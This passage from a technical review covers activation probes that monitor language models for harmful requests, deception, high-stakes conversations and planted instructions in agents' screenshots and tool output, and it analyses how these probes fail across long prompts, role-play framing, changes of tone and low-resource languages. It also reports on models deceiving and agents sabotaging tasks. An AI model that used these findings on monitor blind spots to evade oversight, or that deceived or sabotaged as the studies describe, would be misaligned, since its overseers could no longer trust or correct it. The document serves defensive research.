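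The moving average gives half its weight to the newest token, so one stray token can change it a lot. In the example above, a single token that scores 10 after a long run at −2 would raise the average to 4. Keeping only the maximum is even more sensitive to stray tokens. Kramár and colleagues also trained probes with the maximum from the start, using a design called MultiMax that adds up the maxima of several trained vectors. This reduced the false alarm rate on long prompts from 44.0% to 7.8%, but the rate was 82.1% for a version with 20 vectors.

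Among probes not trained on long text, variants of the window design and the design from AlphaEvolve handled it best. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory.

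The window probe still made many errors on multi-turn conversations. The average of its two error rates there is 19%, compared with 20% for the plain attention probe and 36% for the linear mean. The designs that missed few attacks flagged most of the harmless conversations. The false-alarm rates in the last column are consistent with a test set of 61 conversations, so a difference of 5 percentage points is about three conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a suitable design, and that the multi-turn problem remains partly unsolved.

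### Evidence missed at the last token

A probe that reads only the last token avoids dilution, but it depends on the model carrying the relevant information to that token. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64 to 87% of the same requests inside longer prompts with role play or other framing. They also caught at least 96% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, so a change of benchmark does not explain the drop.

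Doda then applied the same probes at every token. In all 279 missed prompts where the original request could still be located, the probe crossed its threshold somewhere in that request. But the probes also crossed the threshold somewhere in every safe XSTest prompt, so this result is not strong evidence that the last token had lost the information. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores at other positions may mean little.

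Doda got better evidence from a second method, which fits one statistical model to the token sequences of harmful prompts and another to those of harmless prompts, then compares how well each fits a new prompt. It caught 97 to 98% of the requests with added framing and flagged 6 to 15% of the XSTest prompts, while the last-token probes flagged 23 to 36% of them. However, the XSTest prompts had no such framing, so the method may partly detect the framing rather than the request. Doda presents it as a diagnostic, not as a monitor to deploy.

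### Better transfer from varied training data

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes that transferred well to realistic text. The probes detect conversations in which a model's answer, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious consequences. For the training data, GPT-4o invented a range of situations and then wrote messages for each, varying their tone, length, language and style. The researchers removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could label from words such as "trivial".

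McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations with several turns and requests that involve software tools. The workshop abstract of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* gives a mean AUROC above 0.91. Probes that took a mean or weighted average over all tokens did best, and last-token probes did consistently badly. Maximum pooling came close to the best designs on only one dataset, which was medical. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. A malware request, by contrast, can occupy one line of a long prompt, so the best pooling rule depends on the concept being detected as well as the length of the text.

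The test was easier than real traffic because McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous examples and used GPT-4o to label both the training data and the outside datasets, so both followed the same idea of high stakes, though their manual checks largely agreed with its labels. Even so, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

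### A planted instruction in another input channel

An agent that operates a computer reads screenshots, page text and the output of its tools, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for signs of such instructions in the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. They altered one step in each of 80 recorded web-browsing tasks by adding a visible banner, text in the page's underlying structure or text in a tool's output.

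The AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output. These figures do not measure transfer, because Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each channel and tested it on that channel. In their actual transfer test, they trained a probe on two channels and tested it on the third:

| Test channel | AUROC after training on the other two | 95% interval |
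|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 0.752 | 0.616 to 0.887 |
| Page text | 0.592 | 0.478 to 0.717 |
| Banner | 0.512 | 0.399 to 0.618 |

With only 20 test tasks, the results for page text and banners are compatible with guessing.

The banner probe's near-perfect score is also weak evidence that it detects malicious content. When Li and colleagues replaced the malicious instruction with gibberish of the same length, the probe still separated altered steps from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC for separating malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, about chance. An empty coloured rectangle raised the scores much less, so the probe responded mainly to text on a banner. The probe ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718, so the content may have some influence, but the experiment used only five harmless texts.

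The probes for the two text channels had a similar weakness. They scored 0.355 and 0.362 at ranking malicious insertions above harmless ones of roughly the same length, so they usually gave the harmless text the higher score. A probe that detects a banner has nothing to detect in page text, so poor transfer between these probes is not evidence that the model represents malicious instructions differently in each channel.

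### Changes of tone

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception probes still work when the tone changes. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one for honest answers and one for false ones. Probes on the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out examples.

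Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic or sarcastic. From the smallest model to the largest, the mean AUROC across these styles was 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485. Kumar argues that the probes relied on slight differences in style between honest and deceptive answers, and that the larger models erased those differences by following the style instructions more faithfully.

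To test whether broader training data would help, Kumar added pirate, academic, robotic and poetic answers to the training sets of the 4B and 27B models and tested the new probes on the other four styles. For the 27B model, the results were:

| Unseen style | Original probe, layer 27 | No added styles, layer 34 | Four added styles, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
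| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement from the original probe's collapse to the final 0.983 came with the change of layer, although Kumar contrasts the two results and attributes the original probe's fragility to narrow training data. At layer 34, the probe trained without the four added styles already averaged 0.921, so the styles contributed about 0.06. That probe also did as well as its counterpart on the 4B model, which averaged 0.916, so the larger model's apparent weakness had disappeared before the training data changed.

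These figures are somewhat uncertain. Kumar selected layer 34 while training with the added styles, so the choice of layer may have benefited from them. Kumar also does not explain why the 4B probe without added styles averaged 0.78 on these four styles in the first experiment but 0.92 in the second.

### Detecting the instruction to deceive

Between 29 and 41% of the answers that Kumar labelled deceptive were correct, despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected false answers would have had an AUROC of about 0.5 when separating these correct answers from honest ones. Kumar's probes scored 0.999 for the 4B model and 0.998 for the 27B model, practically the same as for false answers. The probes therefore detect that the model has been instructed to deceive, rather than whether its answer is false. Kumar points out that the signal could be an intention to deceive or merely a trace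 of the prompt.

In their role-play study, von Klinski and colleagues first scored true answers after an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones after a character's prompt, then scored both after the character's prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC of three probes from earlier work changed as follows:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
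| Role-play with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The probe whose training data had never let it use the prompt lost almost no performance. The prompt may not explain the other two probes' whole loss, because the true answer in the second test was also unlikely for the character and went against its instructions. In a separate test, where correct answers broke a formatting rule that wrong answers followed, all three probes scored below chance, at 0.170, 0.393 and 0.032. This means that even the probe that had ignored the prompt was affected by whether an answer followed instructions.

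The format of the training text mattered too. A probe trained on plain true and false sentences scored 0.628 when the prompts differed, while one trained on the same facts written as chat replies scored 0.899. The second probe also used a different token, so the chat format may account for only part of the gain.

### Text the model wrote and text written for it

When researchers put a ready-made sentence in a model's reply, the model processes words it did not choose. Such text is easy to label, but the activations it produces may not contain anything like a decision to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained its probes on this kind of text, with honest and deceptive instructions like those of Bajwa and Poesio, and tested them on answers that Gemma 2 9B wrote itself. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites Kirch and colleagues (2026) for the finding that training on text from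 another source makes probes perform worse.

Training on a model's own text does not guarantee transfer either. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared a detector trained on a model's own responses with one trained on a fixed dataset. Both detectors separated deceptive responses from truthful ones almost perfectly when an added instruction had caused the deception, but did little better than guessing when the model had deceived without such an instruction.

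A combined score would hide this failure because only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses were spontaneous, and only 122 of the larger model's 2,928. A detector that was perfect on instructed deception and at chance on spontaneous deception would still have an overall AUROC of 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded transcripts of agents based on nine different models, passed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. This method can monitor an agent whose own activations are unavailable. However, the probe cannot read the agent's intentions and can use only what GLM-4.7-Flash extracts from the transcript, such as a contradiction between the agent's report and the output of its tools.

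Other probes have reportedly transferred better to spontaneous deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructed honesty and deception. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they tested these probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceived without being told to. Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 for their work on Llama-3.3-70B but doesn't name the scenario. The first two probes in the table from von Klinski and colleagues were trained on reproductions of training sets from this work, and their losses are a reason to check whether honest and deceptive test responses share a prompt.

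Probes have also done well at detecting agents that sabotage their tasks. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe had a higher AUROC than every language-model monitor for every agent in one set of tests, and higher recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer across more kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* describes the benchmark as containing 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models wrote, divided into seven datasets. One probe was trained on scripted statements that followed honest or deceptive instructions. Another read the model's activations at the answer "No" when the model was asked whether it had just been deceptive. Both failed on a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge, but a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. The activations therefore differed between lies and honest responses, though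 the last probe may have relied on a cue specific to the benchmark.

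## How language models share a concept between languages, and where they do not

Translating a request changes nearly all of its tokens but should preserve its meaning. Whether a probe trained on English requests works on the translation depends on how much of the model's representation the two languages share. Research on multilingual models suggests that processing is language-specific near the input and output, and that languages share more of it, though not all, in the middle layers.

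### From the input language to the output language

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found early evidence for this layered picture in Llama-2, a family of models trained on text that was 89.7% English. They gave the models short tasks with one obvious answer, such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer and shows which token the model would predict from it. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for "flower" nor the English one had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only towards the end.

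Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts in a space partly separate from the words of any language, but closer to English words than to those of other languages. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English and back, although the result looks like such translation. Their main tests used Chinese words that form a single token, so they are weaker evidence about languages whose words the model splits into pieces.

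Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, changed activations instead of only reading them. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the last token's activation from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. Activations from a different sentence worked equally well, so the copied signal concerned the language and not the content.

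Content followed one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying the activation for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying an activation from another question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, came at about layer 24. Two other models showed the same order, though the first two stages were less distinct in Llama-3.1-8B.

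Qian and Scherrer copied only the last token's activation, so layer 17 is where the content becomes usable at that token, though the model may have computed it earlier at other tokens. A last-token probe placed a few layers too early may therefore find the language clearly encoded but little of the content.

### Shared features and partly shared circuits

Much of the evidence for shared concepts comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions, called features:

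**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**)**v**ᵢ

The number fᵢ(**x**) is the strength of feature i, **v**ᵢ is its direction, and **b** is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many features being active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and many features responded to the same concept in several languages.

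Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Anthropic reports that these features triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. It also reports that larger models share more of this processing between languages. The example is simple, and all three languages have plenty of text.

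In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, using the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They estimated which 32 SAE features most influenced each probe. The overlap between languages, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either set, reached 50%, which means that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features.

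The shared features also mattered most to the probes. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the Llama-3 probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. A probe that relies mainly on such features should transfer well between languages, although grammatical number is a much simpler property than harmfulness.

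Studies of circuits, the sets of model components that together carry out a task, find less complete sharing. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. Models often reused part of the same circuit across languages, but mainly when both languages required the same operation, changing the verb's form to agree with the subject.

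How much sharing researchers find also depends on how much detail they include when comparing circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that most of the same attention heads and feed-forward networks were active in every language it tested. When it also distinguished the signals passed between these components in Gemma 2 2B, the circuits clustered by language, and they differed more between languages that were less closely related or had less similar syntax. Two languages can thus use the same component but different directions within it, and a linear probe depends on the direction.

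### What "language-specific" can mean

A feature can be specific to a language in several ways that affect a probe differently. This invented table gives the average strength of three features on harmless and harmful requests:

| Feature | English, harmless | English, harmful | Korean, harmless | Korean, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies Korean | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Detects harm only in Korean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
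| Detects harm in both, more weakly in Korean | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Only the last two features carry information about harm. The "language-specific features" reported in a study may be any of these kinds, depending on the search method.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, introduced a search method called SAE-LAPE. For each SAE feature, the method first calculates pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which the feature is active. Dividing these shares by their sum gives p′ₖ, and the method then calculates their entropy:

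LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

A feature's entropy across languages is 0 if it is active in only one language, and ln 15 ≈ 2.71 if it is equally common in all 15 languages of the study. A feature active on 40% of German tokens, 15% of French tokens and no tokens in the other languages has an entropy of 0.59.

To qualify, a feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language. The method then assigns it to every language where its activation rate is at least half its highest rate. The feature in the example is specific to German because its 15% rate in French is less than half its 40% rate in German. If its French rate were 25%, it would count as shared by both languages.

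In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million. Most were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. This fits the layered picture near the output but not near the input, where we would expect more language-specific features. The sparse autoencoders may have missed those features because they decompose the outputs of the feed-forward networks rather than the residual stream, which also contains the token embeddings that already differ between languages.

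Further tests confirmed that these features track language. Suppressing one language's features mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language. Strengthening them could make the model write in that language, though often less coherently. Counting the active features identified a text's language almost as accurately as fastText, a standard language-identification tool.

These results support the first meaning in the table, a feature that identifies the language. The 98% rule practically guarantees this outcome because the text came from general-purpose datasets, where a feature that detected harmful requests only in Korean would be active in too few examples to qualify. SAE-LAPE also measures only how often a feature is active, not how strongly, so it would miss a shared feature that is active on the same tokens but weaker in one language.

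Andrylie and colleagues describe some features as capturing cultural knowledge, including Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet. But these Korean features also passed the 98% rule, so they must be active in almost every Korean example. Their descriptions are based on the texts that activate them most strongly, and they are probably active more weakly throughout ordinary Korean text.

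### How each part affects a probe

The three kinds of feature correspond to three parts of an activation. Let y be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The activation of a text in language L is then

**x** = **o**_L + y(a_L**s** + **d**_L) + **ε**

The language offset **o**_L is the average activation of negative texts in that language. The vector **s** is the shared part of the concept, and a_L is its strength in language L. The vector **d**_L is the part of the concept specific to that language, and **ε** is noise, meaning everything else that varies between texts. A probe with direction **w** gives the score

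**w**·**x** = **w**·**o**_L + y(a_L**w**·**s** + **w**·**d**_L) + **w**·**ε**

The offset term **w**·**o**_L shifts all scores in a language equally, like the translation in the first section's invented example, so it changes the threshold that language needs but not the ranking within it. A smaller a_L brings positive and negative scores closer together. A language-specific part **d**_L that is perpendicular to **w** adds nothing to the score, even if it separates the classes clearly.

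Suppose there are three dimensions: one for the shared part of the concept, one for a part found only in English and one for a part found only in the target language. The noise has variance 1 in each. The class means differ by (2, 1, 0) in English and (1.5, 0, 1.5) in the target. A difference-of-means probe trained on English has the direction (2, 1, 0) and length √5. The formula from the earlier two-dimensional example gives the AUROC:

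- English probe on English: Φ(5 / √10) = 0.94
- English probe on the target: Φ(3 / √10) = 0.83
- Probe trained on the target: Φ(4.5 / √9) = 0.93

The target-language activations separate the classes almost as well as the English ones, but the English probe captures only part of that separation. Its dot product with the class difference falls from 5 in English to 3 in the target language. Half of this loss comes from the weaker shared part of the class difference and half from the missing English-only part. The target-only part could have made up for the loss, but the English probe gives that dimension no weight.

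The offset has a separate effect. Scale the probe to length 1 and set its threshold halfway between the two English class means. The last three rows of this table show the target language with different offsets along the probe, relative to English:

| Data | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Target, same offset | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Target, offset 1 lower | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
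| Target, offset 1 higher | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The offset has raised the scores of harmless texts too, so a developer cannot conclude from the recall of 0.89 in the last row alone that the probe transfers well.

### How similar probe directions are between languages

In this example, the English and target probes have a cosine similarity of 0.63. When the noise is equal in all directions, the English probe keeps exactly this fraction of the target probe's class separation, so

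AUROC of foreign probe = Φ(cosine × Φ⁻¹(AUROC of native probe))

If the native probe has an AUROC of 0.93, a foreign probe whose cosine with it is 0.6 would have an AUROC of about 0.82, and one whose cosine is 0.3 would have about 0.67. These figures assume a condition that real activations do not meet, so a measured cosine gives only a rough estimate of transfer.

Li, Zhao and colleagues published early measurements for 16 languages in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024). They machine-translated statements about cities and opinions about hotels, then trained a separate probe for each language and layer. For the hotel opinions in Qwen-1.8B, the German and French probes had cosine similarities above 0.6 with the English probe at most layers. The similarities for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya were typically below 0.3.

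A low cosine between two probes can mean that the concept has a different direction in the second language, or that the second probe did not find the concept. In the same model, the Tamil, Telugu and Oriya probes for statements about cities were only 40 to 47% accurate on new statements in their own language. Such a probe's direction is mostly noise, so it would have a low cosine with any other. Accuracy below 50% may be due to how the data were split. If each city appears in one true and one false statement, a probe that memorises whether each city's training statement was true will tend to get the held-out statement about that city wrong.

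Newer results suggest that a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even in languages other than English. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) compared truth probes in eight models with the models' own judgements of the same claims. Probes trained and tested in the same language still did well in the seven languages other than English, but the models' own judgements trailed the probes by more than in English.

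*Fair Fact-Checking* also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the angles between directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.016, but a direction with a cosine of 0.05 can still separate two classes very well if their means are far enough apart. If the means are 100 standard deviations apart, for instance, that direction separates them by 5 standard deviations.

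Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared English with four African languages. For each language they calculated the difference-of-means direction from safe to unsafe prompts, at layer 16 of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The cosines with the English direction, for literal translations, were:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
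|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

A negative cosine means that unsafe prompts score lower on average than safe ones along the English direction. For Swahili in Llama, the gap between the two averages was 27% of the English gap. If the English AUROC is 0.99 and the spread of scores is the same in both languages, the Swahili AUROC would be about 0.74. For Twi in the same model, the gap was 6% of the English gap, so the AUROC would be about 0.55 under the same assumptions.

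In Mistral, English-trained probes gave unsafe Swahili prompts fairly high scores despite the negative cosine. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the probes may respond to broad features that resemble those of unsafe text. The language offset could also explain the high scores, since it would raise the scores of all Swahili prompts, safe or unsafe. AUROCs on safe and unsafe prompts in the same language would distinguish these explanations, and *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports such AUROCs for English-trained probes.

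*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher cosines between languages for directions associated with harmful use of software tools. Across three models, the cosine was 0.83 to 0.95 between Portuguese and Spanish, and 0.41 to 0.82 between English and Hindi, the least aligned pair. Each language's direction came from translations of the same 35 scenarios. If a model misbehaved mainly in scenarios about one topic, that topic would be a surface cue in every language and would raise the cosines.

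### Why a concept may be represented differently

The most common explanation for weaker probes in some languages is a lack of training text. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that native probes were generally better in languages with more text, but there were exceptions. For statements about cities, probes on Qwen-7B were 97% accurate in Indonesian and 88% in Chinese, although Alibaba, the Chinese company that developed the model, presumably trained it on plenty of Chinese text. One reason may be that Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet and spells many city names as English does. But sharing an alphabet with English is not enough for high accuracy, which was only 65% in Hawaiian and 67% in Turkmen, both written in the Latin alphabet. The amount of text, the script and the quality of the machine translation all varied together, so it is impossible to separate their effects using these results.

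Swahili had a cosine of 0.46 in Llama and a negative cosine in the other two models, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) offers more direct evidence from models trained on different proportions of English. Shared circuits appeared even when no language dominated the training data, so sharing does not require a dominant language. However, this result does not show how much text a language needs for sharing to occur.

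Tokenisation is another possible cause. A tokeniser keeps character sequences that are common in its training data as single tokens and splits rarer ones. A frequent English word is usually one token, while an Amharic word may be split into several fragments that mean little on their own. The model must combine these fragments before it can represent the word's meaning, so the concept may become readable at a later layer than in English. A probe at the layer that works best for English could then be too early to detect the concept in Amharic.

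Splitting words into more tokens also dilutes a mean-pooled score. Suppose a request has five words and only the harmful one raises the score. The token that raises it scores 10 on average and the others score 0, with independent noise of standard deviation 2 on each token. Over n tokens, the average scores of harmful and harmless requests differ by 10/n and the noise in each average is 2/√n, so the separation is 5/√n standard deviations. In English, where each word is one token in this example, n is 5 and the AUROC is 0.94. If another language splits every word into three tokens, and only the last token of the harmful word raises the score, n is 15 and the AUROC is 0.82, even though the model represents the word equally well.

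Evidence for this mechanism in real probes is limited. Oppong and colleagues saw corrupted Amharic script in the models' answers and say that splitting words into many tokens likely distorted their measurements. But Amharic did not consistently have the lowest cosines. In Mistral, its cosine was slightly positive, while the cosine for Swahili, which is written in the Latin alphabet, was clearly negative. Researchers could test the mechanism by forcing a tokeniser to split English words into more pieces, which changes the tokens but not the language.

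An SAE trained mostly on English can make languages appear more or less alike than they are. A direction that matters only in Amharic barely affects the reconstruction of English text, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it. The direction then ends up in the reconstruction error or spread across unrelated features. Researchers who examine only the features may overestimate how much the languages share, or may conclude that the model lacks the concept in Amharic. A probe on raw activations does not have this problem. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text and checked that the SAEs also reconstructed other languages well, but an SAE can reconstruct text well on average and still miss a small direction.

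Qian and Scherrer found that adding the difference between average activations switched the output to English, but adding and removing selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not. At layer 15 of Gemma, the 50 highest-ranked features accounted for only 48% of that difference. The SAEs reconstructed activations much less accurately in the other models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the norm of the reconstruction error was 45 to 74% of the activation's norm, so failing to find a feature there is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

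People in different cultures may express a concept differently or disagree about what it covers. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite the translated prompts with local references and idioms while keeping the harmful intent. The cosine similarity between the directions for literal and rewritten prompts was 0.95 to 0.996, and for Swahili in Llama, the literal and rewritten versions each kept about 27% of the English gap. Most of the difference from English was therefore present in the literal translations.

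However, both directions start from the same average of safe prompts. If the safe prompts differ from the unsafe ones in length or topic, that difference appears in both directions and raises their cosine similarity. The rewriting also kept every prompt harmful, so the experiment tested changes of expression but not requests that are acceptable in one culture and harmful in another, where the label would change.

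## Probes trained in one language and tested in another

A probe trained on English requests can fail in Swahili for the three reasons described earlier: Swahili needs a different threshold, the concept lies along a different direction, or a linear probe cannot detect it. Distinguishing these requires measuring the AUROC on Swahili data of both the English probe and a probe trained on Swahili. Research on harmful requests has mostly studied probes trained on English, and two studies from 2026 reached almost opposite conclusions about how well these probes transfer to other languages.

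### Harmful requests that models answer

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compares how often three chat models refuse harmful requests with how well the models' activations separate those requests from harmless ones. It uses PolyRefuse, a dataset that Xinpeng Wang and colleagues created for *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). Wang and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, then used Google Translate to translate them into 13 other languages. Aziz and colleagues added nine more, for a total of 23 including English.

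They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten languages with more than 1% count as high-resource. The six with less than 0.1% count as low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models refused these shares of the harmful requests:

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
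| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

Refusals of harmless requests stayed much rarer, at about 10% in the low-resource languages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse harmful requests than harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues then took the last token's activation at one layer of each model and calculated the difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless requests, using pooled data from the ten high-resource languages. Without any adjustment, this direction separated the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. They conclude that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures to refuse, and they think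 the models often represent the harm but do not act on it.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the range associated with refusal in other languages. Thresholds set on high-resource data often fitted the target language badly, especially for Qwen and Llama, and a few labelled examples in that language improved them. These results support the explanation that the threshold has moved.

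It may not be the whole explanation, though. In the previous section's decomposition, a language offset shifts all scores equally, while a weaker shared part of the concept lowers only the harmful scores, which reduces the AUROC. Aziz and colleagues describe a fall in the harmful scores, and an AUROC of 0.85 is compatible with a large loss of separation between the classes. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the class means are 3.3 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.99 and 1.5 apart at 0.85. With the threshold reset to give a false-positive rate of 5%, recall would be 95% at an AUROC of 0.99 and 43% at 0.85.

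The other doubt is that translation preserves many of the surface cues that separate AdvBench from Alpaca. For example, a command to explain how to make explosives usually keeps both its imperative form and its topic when translated into Khmer. A direction that partly tracks such cues would transfer to every language in which the model represents them, whether or not the model represents harm in that language.

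Aziz and colleagues also tested classifiers built from the high-resource activations on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and three regional languages. With one harmful and one harmless example to set the threshold, the best classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.90 for Gemma, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama. The transfer therefore does not depend on machine-translated harmful prompts, although the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca. Most of the errors were on prompts about topics such as privacy leaks and misleading information, which contain fewer openly dangerous words than requests about weapons. This suggests that the classifiers rely partly on such words.

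### Hard negatives in nine languages

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda tested whether probes still transfer between languages when the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. They trained logistic regression probes on English prompts and applied them to translations in nine languages, using Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The easy condition used harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, while the hard condition used the unsafe and safe prompts of XSTest. Each condition had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. They trained a separate probe for each condition, at the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC in English.

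| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
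| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In the easy condition, the probes transfer well, as Aziz and colleagues found. In the hard condition, they still work well in the high- and medium-resource languages, but they do much worse in Telugu and Swahili and little better than chance in Amharic. For Qwen, the two conditions differ by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that the opposite conclusion depends on easy negatives.

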